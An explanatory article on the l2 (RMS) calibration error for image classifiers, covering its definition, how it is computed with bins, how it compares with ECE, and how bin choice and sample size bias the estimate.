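# The l2 calibration error: measuring whether an image classifier's confidence matches its accuracy

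## Why 60% confidence should be right 60% of the time

The l2 calibration error measures how closely an image classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, the share of its labels that are right. A classifier attaches a probability, its confidence, to every label it gives. Of the photographs it labels with 60% confidence, about 60% should have the right label. The l2 calibration error is calculated by taking the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, squaring the gaps, averaging them and taking the square root. It is therefore also called the RMS (root-mean-square) calibration error. A value of zero means that confidence and accuracy match at every level.

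### From a photograph to a percentage

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. The best-known list has 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to household tools, and comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each photograph, the network computes one number per class, called the logit of that class. Logits can be positive or negative, and only the differences between them matter for what follows.

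A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. For example, a network with three classes might output logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.3 for dog and 0.2 for fox when given a photograph. The exponentials are 7.39, 3.67 and 1.22, which add up to 12.28, so the probabilities are about 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability (cat), and the confidence is that probability, 60%.

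Softmax only makes the outputs positive and makes them add up to one, so the 60% need not match how often such a prediction is right. If the three logits were doubled, the network would still predict cat, but with a confidence of 78%. Doubling the logits for every image would leave the network's mistakes unchanged and make it more confident in each. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) reports that a network produced scores too close to zero and one when separating vehicles from everything else in the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures.

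Accuracy is the share of images that a model assigns to the right class. Researchers measure it on a test set of labelled images kept out of training, and the result applies to other images only to the extent that they resemble the test set. A difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on is called distribution shift, and its effect can be drastic. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built a test set called ImageNet-A from 7,500 photographs that classifiers of one common design, ResNet-50, had got wrong. DenseNet-121, a network that was not used to select the photographs, classifies around 2% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

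### The definition

A classifier is calibrated on a population of images if

P(prediction right | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

The vertical bar means "given that", so the formula covers only the images in the population that receive confidence c. The share of right predictions among them should be c. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates its version of the formula with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. *CalCErt* (2026), a paper on medical image classifiers, still states the definition in the same form.

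A classifier is overconfident at a given confidence level if its confidence exceeds the share of right predictions, and underconfident if it falls short. It can be overconfident at one level and underconfident at another, which is why the words "for every c" matter. For example, a classifier might give half its images 90% confidence and the other half 50%, and be right on 70% of each half. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%, yet it is calibrated at neither level. However, a classifier that is calibrated at every level must have an average confidence equal to its accuracy, as averaging both sides of the formula over all the images shows.

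Calibration also depends on the population of images, because the probability in the formula is taken over a particular mix of pictures and true labels. A different mix can give a different answer, so a claim that a model is calibrated should specify the images. DenseNet-121, for example, gets about 2% of the photographs in ImageNet-A right, so it could be calibrated there only if its average confidence were also about 2%, however well it does on ordinary photographs.

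The condition also cannot be checked exactly. Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two images share the same value, and there are too few images at exactly 0.6 to measure accuracy there. In practice, researchers group predictions with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Binning affects the result in ways that take some care to work out.

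### Weather forecasters got there first

The idea is much older than neural networks. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), reprints a table that Hallenbeck published in 1920. The table sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten ranges of probability and gives the percentage of forecasts in each range that were followed by rain. A modern calibration check makes the same comparison, with a correct label in place of rain. In the 40 to 49% range, it rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low.

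Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) later showed how this check relates to the overall quality of a forecast. It splits the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error, into three terms: the uncertainty of the weather itself, reliability (meteorologists' word for calibration), and resolution, which concerns how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Ten years later, DeGroot and Fienberg extended a similar split to a family of scores. Guo and colleagues cite them, among other sources, for the reliability diagram, the standard plot in the field. It plots the share of right predictions against confidence, and a calibrated classifier lies on the diagonal.

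People can do this. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) reports Murphy and Winkler's finding that experienced weather forecasters are, on the whole, well calibrated.

Neural networks have a more mixed record. In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks of that time typically gave well-calibrated probabilities when choosing between two classes. Guo and colleagues later compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

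"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" traces the overconfidence to how networks are trained, but doesn't claim to prove the cause. Training lowers a loss that depends on the probability the network gives to the true class. Once the network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, training can lower the loss further by raising the confidence of predictions that are already right. In one of the paper's runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the same loss, measured on test images, got worse, so the network became more accurate as its probabilities became less reliable.

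According to *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), Johansson and Gabrielsson tested small networks on 25 two-class tasks in 2019 and found that they too are often poorly calibrated. Older networks may never have deserved their reputation for good calibration, so it is probably an overstatement to say that networks used to be calibrated and then got worse. The result for the ResNet holds either way.

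### What a wrong percentage costs

Confidence needs to match accuracy when somebody acts on the confidence itself. A program that only picks the most probable class makes no use of the probability, as an overview of calibration by appliedAI, a German organisation, points out. In automated diagnosis, however, a doctor should take over whenever the network's confidence is low. How low depends on the consequences of each decision, and turning those consequences into a rule about confidence takes several assumptions.

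Suppose that a person always labels images correctly, and that asking one costs 1 unit, a wrong label from the machine costs 3, and a right label costs nothing. The goal is the lowest average cost. For any group of images in which a share q of the machine's labels is right, accepting those labels costs an average of 3 × (1 − q) per image, compared with 1 for asking a person. Accepting therefore costs less exactly when 3 × (1 − q) < 1, which means q is above 2/3.

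The threshold of 2/3 applies to q, a real-world frequency, but whoever runs the machine sees only the confidence c. To apply the threshold to c instead, they must also assume that c equals q, which is what calibration means.

This is called Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. In the version in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for declining to answer is between zero and the penalty for an error, and the machine should answer only when its label is probable enough to justify the risk. If the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 0.8. In the example here it is a third, so the threshold is 2/3. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only if the true probabilities are known exactly, and in practice nobody knows them.

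Now suppose the last assumption fails, and a model gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 images but is right on only 60% of them. Since 80% is above 2/3, the rule accepts every label. If the confidence were accurate, the expected cost would be 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 per image, or 600 units in total. The actual cost is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 per image, or 1,200 units. Asking a person about every image would have cost 1,000 units, so relying on the model's confidence was worse than not using the model at all.

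Underconfidence also wastes money, though less visibly. If the model reports 60% confidence but is right 80% of the time, each of these images goes to a person at a cost of 1, when accepting the model's labels would have cost an average of 0.6 per image.

A gap between confidence and accuracy does not always lead to a bad decision, however. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence and is right 85% of the time. The rule accepts its labels at a real cost of 0.45 per image. This is three times the 0.15 that the confidence implied, but still far below 1, so accepting the labels is still the right decision. According to *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), calibration ensures "no surprises", meaning that the cost turns out as the predictions implied, and "no regrets", meaning that no other way of acting on the same predictions would have done better on average. In this example, only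 "no regrets" holds.

Confidence should match accuracy at every level because the threshold changes with the costs. For one fixed set of costs, the model only needs to get images onto the right side of 2/3. But if a wrong label costs 10 instead of 3, the threshold rises to 90%. A model that gives 95% confidence and is right 85% of the time still has its labels accepted, at an average cost of 1.5 per image, when asking would cost 1. The same gap was harmless under the old costs because 85% is also above 2/3. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the general result that predictions are calibrated if and only if acting on them as if they were true is the best use of them in every decision task. The theorem concerns yes-or-no events, such as whether a label is right.

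A second, more practical objection is that someone who notices that this model's labels with 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time can simply stop accepting labels at 80%. But this is already recalibration, because that person has looked up the real accuracy behind the stated confidence. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes the same step with rain forecasts. If it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 40%, and on 80% of the days with a forecast of 60%, changing the forecasts to 20% and 80% makes them trustworthy again. Silva Filho and colleagues add that a hand-tuned threshold has to be found again whenever the mix of classes or how serious each kind of error is changes, whereas the probabilities need to be corrected only once.

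The argument for calibration holds only when people act on the classifier's confidence. It is strongest when the consequences of a mistake differ between users or are not known in advance.

### Cases that strain the definition

When a classifier labels a photograph "cat" with 60% confidence, the label is either right or wrong, so that one photograph can't show whether 60% was the right number. Dawid discussed the same problem with rain forecasts. Roberts had proposed in 1968 that the "true" chance of rain on a given day is the frequency of rain among all days identical to it in every relevant respect. Dawid doubted that anyone could select such days in practice, or that two forecasters would agree on the selection. Calibration avoids the problem by grouping days according to the forecast itself. For a classifier, the 60% describes the whole group of images that received 60% confidence, not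 any one image. Showing that a classifier is miscalibrated therefore takes many predictions, and a single mistake is not enough, even at 99% confidence.

But a classifier can pass this test even when its confidence is wrong for individual labels. Suppose 200 images receive 60% confidence. The classifier labels 100 of them "cat" and is right on 90, and it labels the other 100 "dog" and is right on 30. Together that makes 120 right out of 200, exactly 60%, so the classifier passes at this confidence level. With the costs from before, the rule sends all 200 images to a person, for a total of 200 units. Someone who knew the accuracy for each label would accept the cat labels, at 3 units for each of the 10 errors, and send only the images labeled "dog" to a person, at 100 units, for a total of 130.

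Asking about all 200 images was the best rule that uses only the confidence, so calibration's "no regrets" promise holds despite the missing 70 units. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) separates calibration regret, which comes from misreading the confidence, from grouping regret, which comes from giving unlike cases the same confidence. Here the calibration regret is zero, and the whole loss is grouping regret. Correcting the confidence alone cannot remove this loss, because any such correction turns every 60% into the same new number. Removing it would require using more information, such as the predicted label, or demanding calibration within each subgroup separately.

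A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) describes a model that outputs 50% for every image in a set that is half cats and half dogs. Half of its predictions are right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help distinguish a cat from a dog. Dawid had already made the same point about a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning.

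A classifier can also be perfectly accurate but terribly calibrated. In a hypothetical example from appliedAI, a classifier always picks the right class, but its confidence is barely above an even split among the classes, which is just over 50% when there are two.

Under the cost rule, both classifiers send every image to a person because their confidence always stays below 2/3, so neither saves anything. For the classifier that is always right, replacing "51%" with "100%" reduces the cost to zero. No replacement helps the one that always outputs 50%, because it doesn't distinguish cats from dogs. A low calibration error is therefore no evidence that a classifier classifies well. Forecasters have long used scores, such as the Brier score, that measure both calibration and the ability to tell classes apart.

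### Which of the probabilities has to match

So far we have considered only the largest probability. But a classifier gives every class a probability, such as the 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% fox in the earlier example, and a stricter definition of calibration can use all of them.

Calibration of the top prediction concerns only the highest probability. Among all images with a top probability of 60%, whatever the predicted class, 60% of the predictions should be right. Per-class calibration concerns one class at a time, including images where that class wasn't the top prediction. Among all images given a 10% chance of being a fox, 10% should be foxes. Full calibration concerns all the probabilities together. Among all images given exactly 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% fox, 60% should be cats, 30% dogs and 10% foxes.

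The lower probabilities can matter a lot. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnosis of 50% for a benign tumour, 10% for an aggressive cancer and 40% for a long list of other conditions. The patient will care about the 10%. In appliedAI's example, a car's camera identifies something on the road as a frog with 60% confidence, and whether the car should swerve depends on whether the remaining 40% is for a cat or a human.

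Full calibration implies the other two. One might expect per-class calibration to imply calibration of the top prediction as well, but Silva Filho and colleagues give a counterexample with 40 cases in four groups of ten:

| Predicted probabilities for classes 1, 2, 3 | Actual numbers in classes 1, 2, 3 | Confidence | Right predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 | 0.4 | 4 of 10 |
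| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 | 0.4 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 | 0.6 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 | 0.6 | 7 of 10 |

Taken one class at a time, the probabilities match how often each class occurs. Class 1, for instance, gets a probability of 0.4 in the second and third groups, and 8 of those 20 cases (40%) belong to it. The top predictions are right 12 times out of 20 at a confidence of 0.6, which matches, but only 7 times out of 20 (35%) at 0.4. The per-class test combines the second and third groups because class 1 has a probability of 0.4 in both. The test of the top prediction leaves out the ten cases in the third group at 0.4, because class 1 is not the predicted class there.

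The terminology varies between papers. Silva Filho and colleagues use "confidence calibration" for what Kumar and colleagues call "top-label calibration". Others use "top-label" for a stricter condition, which requires the top prediction to be calibrated separately for each predicted class. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) calls this class-wise confidence calibration. The 200 images above, with their 90% for cats and 30% for dogs, meet the first condition at 60% confidence but fail the second. A paper that reports "top-label calibration" could mean either, so readers have to check its formula.

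The top prediction is enough for deciding whether to accept a label or ask a person, because that decision depends only on whether the label is right. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) bases its method on this and calls the stronger notions of calibration both difficult and useless for such purposes. "Useless" is too strong when some errors are more serious than others, as they are for the driver of that car, but the stronger notions are difficult to check. With 1,000 equally common classes, a set of 25,000 labelled images contains only 25 of each, which is very few for checking a single class, and checking full calibration would take many images with nearly the same thousand probabilities. For this reason, most published figures for image classifiers concern the top prediction, and from here on "calibrated" means calibrated in the top prediction.

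## How the binned l2 calibration error is defined and computed

In practice no network is exactly calibrated, so what matters is how far its confidence lies from its accuracy. The l2 calibration error expresses this as a single number for a whole population of images:

l2 calibration error = √( E[ (P(right | C) − C)² ] )

C is the classifier's confidence on an image drawn at random from the population. P(right | C) is the share of right predictions among all images with that confidence, and the difference between C and P(right | C) is the gap at that level. E is the expected value, an average over all images, so confidence levels that the classifier uses often count more. The square root returns the result to the scale of confidence, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

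The earlier classifier gives half its images 90% confidence and the other half 50%, and is right on 70% of each half. The gaps, accuracy minus confidence, are −0.20 and +0.20. Both squares are 0.04, so their average is 0.04, and the l2 calibration error is the square root of that, 0.20.

This was easy because the classifier used only two confidence values, whereas a real network gives nearly every image its own.

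Researchers group images into bins because a group's share of right predictions is a useful estimate of accuracy only if the group contains enough images. If every image is its own group, even a perfectly calibrated classifier can appear to have a large error. Suppose such a classifier gives all its images confidences very close to 0.6, no two of them equal, and is right on 60% of them. The accuracy of a group of one image is either 1 or 0, so the gap is about 0.4 for the right predictions and 0.6 for the wrong ones. The mean squared gap is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, and its square root is about 0.49, although the true calibration error is zero.

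### Sort, cut, average, square, weight, take the root

The binned formula replaces each confidence level with a bin:

l2 calibration error ≈ √( Σ_b (n_b / n) × (acc_b − conf_b)² )

Here n is the number of test images and n_b the number in bin b. The bin's accuracy is acc_b and its mean confidence is conf_b. The result is a plug-in estimate, because it puts the observed accuracies straight into the formula in place of the true ones, which nobody knows. (It can come out too high or too low, depending on the bins and the size of the test set.)

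Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, wrote the calculation out as a short algorithm. For an image classifier it goes like this:

1. Run the classifier on a labelled test set. For each image, record the confidence, and a 1 if the predicted class is right or a 0 if it is wrong.
2. Sort the images by confidence, from lowest to highest.
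3. Cut the sorted list into bins of a chosen size, say 100 images. If the last bin comes out short, merge it with the one before.
4. In each bin, average the confidences, then average the ones and zeros. The second average is the bin's accuracy.
5. Subtract one average from the other and square the difference.
6. Multiply each squared gap by the bin's share of the images, add up the results and take the square root.

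The weights in step 6 matter when the bins differ in size. For example, with 1,050 images and a bin size of 100, step 3 produces nine bins of 100 and a last bin of 150, which has 1.5 times the weight of each of the others. The procedure does not use the classes after step 1, so it works the same way for a classifier with ten classes or a thousand.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, and the sorted list is cut into five bins of 200. In the first bin the confidences add up to 60 and 56 predictions are right, so the mean confidence is 0.30 and the accuracy is 0.28. The other bins work the same way:

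| Bin | Mean confidence | Right predictions | Accuracy | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 56 of 200 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 90 of 200 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 120 of 200 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 140 of 200 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 180 of 200 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.0064 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.0418. Each bin holds a fifth of the images, so the weighted average is 0.00836, and its square root, 0.091, is the l2 calibration error.

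Two other common measures use the same table. The l1 version averages the gaps without squaring them:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

The expected calibration error (ECE) in the example is 0.40 / 5 = 0.080. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.15. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. It doesn't account for bin size, so a bin with four images can determine the result for a test set of thousands. It is usually abbreviated MCE, but Kumar and colleagues use that abbreviation for "marginal calibration error", a per-class measure.

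### The same five bins as a picture

On a reliability diagram, each bin becomes one point. The five bins in the example give points at (0.30, 0.28), (0.50, 0.45), (0.70, 0.60), (0.85, 0.70) and (0.98, 0.90). All of them lie below the diagonal, so the classifier is overconfident in every bin. The gap is the vertical distance from a point to the diagonal. It grows from 0.02 at the first point to 0.15 at the fourth, then falls to 0.08 at the fifth.

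The diagram shows where the classifier is miscalibrated and in which direction, neither of which can be worked out from the value 0.091 alone. Guo and colleagues draw bars instead of points and colour the gaps red, so the maximum calibration error is the length of the longest red bar.

The other two measures can't be read off the diagram, because it doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains. If the fourth bin had the same confidence and accuracy but held only 20 images, the l2 calibration error would fall to 0.073. With 2,000 images, it would rise to 0.132. The five points would be in the same places in both cases. Guo and colleagues supply the missing information by printing a histogram of the confidences next to the diagram.

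Bins with equal numbers of predictions avoid the problem differently. Each point on the plot then represents the same number of images, so the points are closer together where more of the classifier's confidences fall. Nguyen and O'Connor count this as an advantage. They also recommend using the plot to judge how fine the analysis is, because where the points are far apart, there is little data and the details of the curve between them are unknown.

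### What squaring does to the gaps

The l1 and l2 norms are two ways of measuring the size of a list of numbers. The l1 norm adds up the absolute values, and the l2 norm takes the square root of the sum of squares. Because of the squaring, the l2 calibration error gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy than the l1 version does.

If all five bins have a gap of 0.10, the l1 and l2 versions both give 0.10. If four bins have no gap and the fifth has a gap of 0.50, the l1 version still gives 0.50 / 5 = 0.10, but the l2 version gives √(0.25 / 5) = 0.22. In the worked example, the fourth bin accounts for 38% of the sum of the gaps and 54% of the sum of their squares.

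The l1 version can never exceed the l2 version if the bins are the same. To see why, write g_b for the size of the gap in bin b and w_b for the bin's share of the images, and let m be the weighted average of the gaps, which is the l1 error. A weighted average of squares cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ Σ_b w_b (g_b − m)² = Σ_b w_b g_b² − m²

The squared l2 error equals the squared l1 error plus the variance of the gap sizes across bins. The l2 error is therefore at least as large as the l1 error, and the two are equal only when every bin has a gap of the same size.

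The l1 error also sets an upper limit on the l2 error. No gap can be larger than 1, so squaring never makes a gap larger, and the squared l2 error is at most the l1 error. If a paper reports an ECE of 0.04, the l2 error on the same bins could be anything from 0.04 to 0.20, so converting one into the other requires the data for each bin.

The choice can change which of two classifiers looks better calibrated. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, report both versions for the same networks, with about 100 predictions per bin. Half of each test set was ordinary test images, and the other half was images from outside the network's classes, on which every prediction counts as wrong. After a standard recalibration, a network for reading house numbers had an l1 error of 10.9% and an l2 error of 22.3%. A network for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100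 had 11.3% and 14.7%. The house-number network is slightly better by the l1 version and much worse by the l2 version because the sizes of its gaps vary more. By the variance formula, their standard deviation is roughly 19 percentage points, compared with 9 for the CIFAR-100 network.

There is a reason to give large gaps this extra weight, and it comes from the costs of acting on a confidence. Take the earlier rule, which accepts a label when the confidence is above a threshold t and otherwise asks a person. Let a wrong label cost 1 unit, so that asking costs 1 − t. Suppose the confidence c is higher than the true share of right predictions q. This overconfidence only does harm when the threshold falls between q and c, and it then costs t − q per image. If nobody knows the costs in advance, and every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average loss is

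∫ (t − q) dt, from t = q to t = c, which equals (c − q)² / 2.

Underconfidence gives the same result. Doubling the gap quadruples the average loss, because more thresholds fall inside the gap and the typical loss at each is larger. In the five-bin example, if all images in a bin had the same confidence, the expected loss would be 0.00836 / 2 = 0.0042 units per image, or about four wrong labels per 1,000 images. The argument depends on the spread of thresholds, since with a single known threshold only gaps that cross it cause any loss.

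### The missing sign

The l2 calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because squaring a gap removes its sign. A classifier that is overconfident by 0.10 in every bin has an error of 0.10, and so does one that is underconfident by 0.10 in every bin. The difference matters because overconfidence leads people to check too few labels, while underconfidence leads them to check too many. The ECE, which is the l1 version, has the same limitation because it uses absolute values.

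The simplest remedy is to report the average confidence minus the accuracy alongside the error. In the five-bin example, the average confidence is 0.666 and the accuracy is 0.586, so the difference is +0.080 and the classifier is overconfident overall. This difference equals the ECE, which can happen only if no bin is underconfident. When the difference is close to zero and the ECE is not, the classifier is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

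The l2 calibration error has no sign, which makes some published figures hard to interpret. *AUGMIX* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports the error on the CIFAR-10 test images, measured in bins of 100 predictions and averaged over four networks. Standard training gave 5.7%, while Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, gave 13.9%. On CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same test images with added noise, blur and other damage, standard training had the larger error, at 23.0% compared with 11.4% for Mixup.

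These figures alone don't show whether Mixup made the networks overconfident or underconfident on clean images. In the same paper, the four Mixup networks got only 5.2% of the clean images wrong on average, so their average confidence could be at most 5.2 percentage points above their accuracy. An l2 error of 13.9% is therefore more likely to come from underconfidence. That would also fit the better result on damaged images, where accuracy drops and low confidence is closer to the actual accuracy, although the figures don't prove this explanation.

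Overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel out, however, because step 4 averages before squaring. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) constructs an extreme case with 1,000 predictions. The classifier gives 450 of them a confidence of 0.52 and gets them all wrong, and it gives the other 550 a confidence of 0.58 and gets them all right. If both groups fall into one bin, the mean confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the calibration error is 0.003. In separate bins, the gaps are 0.52 and 0.42 and the l2 error is 0.47. Ten bins of equal width put both groups in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, while fifteen such bins separate them with a border at 0.533.

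### Equal widths or equal counts

There are two usual ways to draw the bin borders. Equal-width bins split the scale from 0 to 1 evenly, whatever the predictions are. With 15 bins, each is about 0.067 wide. The AugMix paper attributes that number of bins to Guo and colleagues. Equal-count bins, which the algorithm above produces, each hold the same number of predictions, so their borders depend on the classifier's output. The AugMix paper uses 100 predictions per bin, which splits the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into 100 bins.

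Equal-width bins are easy to describe and have the same borders for every classifier, but predictions usually fill them very unevenly. According to Nixon and colleagues, neural networks are typically so confident that one or two of the 10 to 20 bins contribute most of the ECE. With two classes, the larger probability is never below 0.5, so the lowest seven of 15 bins are always empty.

Nguyen and O'Connor introduced equal-count bins to address this problem in language tasks, where most probabilities are near 0 or 1. They based their argument on the standard error of a bin's accuracy, which is how far it typically deviates from the true value by chance. For a bin of β predictions with accuracy p, the standard error is about √(p(1 − p) / β), which is never more than 0.5 / √β. With 100 predictions in every bin, it is at most five percentage points. Equal-width bins do not guarantee such a limit,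 because a bin might contain only three predictions.

However, equal-count binning makes some bins very wide. If 9,900 of 10,000 confidences are above 0.9 and the other 100 are scattered between 0.2 and 0.9, bins of 100 would put all the scattered ones into a single bin, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own equal-count measure. The bin borders also differ between classifiers, so the third bin of one network may cover a different range of confidences from the third bin of another.

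The type of bin can matter more than the choice between l1 and l2. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight recalibration methods on CIFAR-10 with 32 versions of the calibration error. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, ranked first with equal-width bins and fifth with equal-count bins, under both l1 and l2. The predictions were the same in each case, though this is only one network on one set of images.

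The same paper recommends equal-count bins and the l2 version, and its case for the bins is stronger. When Nixon and colleagues varied the number of bins from 10 to 50, equal-count bins gave more consistent rankings than equal-width bins. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.59 for equal-count bins and 0.37 for equal-width bins. However, the l1 versions were more stable than the l2 versions in that test (0.54 against 0.43). A second test measured how well different versions of the calibration error agreed about which of ten models were best calibrated. The l2 versions did better than the l1 versions on CIFAR-10 (0.60 against 0.43) and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, but worse on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits (0.19 against 0.35). Equal-count bins did worse than equal-width bins on all three sets. The evidence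 for l2 is therefore mixed, and the argument from unknown costs is a better reason to prefer it.

### One measure, two names

The average squared gap is the reliability term in Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the Brier score. In 2015, Nguyen and O'Connor took the square root of this term and called the result the "RMS calibration error". They chose squared gaps over a logarithmic measure because the latter can grow towards infinity when a probability is near zero, and they worried that small estimation errors would then have large effects.

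The classifiers worked on text. In one experiment, two models predicted whether a tweet had originally contained a smiley. On 100,000 test tweets, grouped into bins of 5,000, a simple model called naive Bayes had an l2 calibration error of 0.105, and logistic regression had 0.041. Naive Bayes predicted the labels slightly better, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 73.8% against 72.9%.

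In that experiment, the probability referred to one fixed event, the presence of a smiley. An image classifier chooses among many classes, so the event must be redefined as "the predicted class is right". The 2018 Outlier Exposure paper by Hendrycks and colleagues used the measure in this form and called the l1 version the "MAD calibration error". The 2019 AugMix paper kept the formula and the name "RMS calibration error".

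In the same year, Kumar and colleagues treated the measure as one of a family, the lp calibration errors, which replace the power of 2 with any number p of at least 1 and the square root with the p-th root. The lp calibration error equals the ECE when p = 1 and approaches the largest gap as p grows. Kumar and colleagues use the l2 version by default and describe it as the most common, citing several works from meteorology. Nixon and colleagues call the ECE the most popular metric, which is a more accurate description of research on neural networks.

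In the ImageNet-A paper's appendix on calibration, Hendrycks and colleagues use the name "l2 calibration error" and cite Kumar and colleagues for it. Three papers with Hendrycks as first author therefore use two names, l2 calibration error and RMS calibration error, for the same measure. The appendix doesn't specify the bins, and Kumar and colleagues discuss both equal-width and equal-count bins, so the citation doesn't show which kind was used. Lee and Chowdhary (2025), in *AssertBench*, applied the RMS calibration error to the confidence, from 0 to 100, that language models state when they judge whether a claim is true.

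Papers also report the number in different forms. The AugMix and Outlier Exposure papers use percentages, so the five-bin classifier's error would appear as 9.1. Kumar and colleagues plot the squared calibration error in some of their figures, where the same classifier would be at 0.0084. Its ECE would be 0.080, or 8.0 as a percentage. Any of these numbers might be labeled "calibration error".

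## How bins and sample size distort the estimate

The binned formula only estimates the l2 calibration error, and the estimate can be too low or too high. Wide bins make it too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence inside a bin cancel out. Bins with few predictions make it too high, because the share of correct predictions in a small group differs from the true accuracy by chance. Using more, narrower bins reduces the first error but increases the second, because each bin holds fewer predictions.

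### Gaps that cancel inside a bin

In the earlier case with confidences of 0.52 and 0.58, the l2 calibration error was 0.47 with separate bins but only 0.003 when both groups shared a bin, because the binned formula averages the gaps within each bin before squaring them.

Averaging first can never give the larger result, because the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, as in the comparison of the l1 and l2 errors. (This is a special case of Jensen's inequality, which covers every function that curves upwards as the square does.) Applying it to the gaps in each bin, on a test set so large that chance plays no part, gives

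squared binned error = squared true error − average variance of the gap within bins.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the binned error is at most the true error for every lp calibration error, including the ECE. Their proof also shows that splitting bins never lowers the binned error, as long as every new bin lies inside an old one. Going from 15 equal-width bins to 30 meets this condition, but going from 15 to 20 does not, because the borders move.

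In the worst case, binning can hide a calibration error of almost 0.5. Kumar and colleagues construct a classifier whose confidences all lie between 0.49 and 0.51. In a bin with a mean confidence of 0.50, it is right on every image in the lower half of the bin and wrong on every image in the upper half. The bin's accuracy is then 0.50, so the binned error is zero. At each single confidence level, however, the accuracy is either 0 or 1, so the true error is at least 0.49.

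This construction works for any finite set of bins, because the right and wrong predictions can alternate more finely as bins are added. A real network's accuracy is unlikely to jump between 0 and 1 with tiny changes in confidence. But the example shows that a binned error is weak evidence of the true error unless one assumes something about how accuracy varies with confidence. Kumar and colleagues point out that nobody can verify such an assumption from data.

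They also looked for hidden error in a real network, VGG16, which classifies 64.3% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. They used 20,000 of the validation images to recalibrate the network, 5,000 to choose bins with equal counts, and the remaining 25,000 to measure the l2 calibration error. The error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins and was at least twice as high with finer bins. The ECE on ImageNet also rose with finer bins, whether the bins had equal widths or equal counts. On CIFAR-10, they had only 8,000 images for the measurement, and the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the ECE rose.

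### A calibrated classifier that looks miscalibrated

Real test sets are finite, and chance alone then produces gaps. Take a perfectly calibrated classifier and a bin of m predictions, all with confidence p. The gap then comes only from chance, so the average squared gap is the square of the standard error given earlier for a bin's accuracy:

average squared gap = p(1 − p) / m.

In a bin of 100 predictions with confidence near 0.5, the average squared gap is 0.25 / 100 = 0.0025. If all the bins are like this one, the estimated l2 calibration error is about √0.0025 = 0.05, although the true value is zero. Near a confidence of 0.1 or 0.9, the average squared gap is 0.09 / 100 = 0.0009 and the estimated error is about 0.03. Near 0.99, the estimated error is about 0.01.

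A bigger test set doesn't lower this noise floor if each bin holds the same number of predictions. With bins of 100, the floor is the same for a million images as for 10,000. If the number of bins stays fixed instead, each bin gains predictions as the test set grows, and the floor falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of images. The ECE also has a floor, about 0.04 for bins of 100 near a confidence of 0.5.

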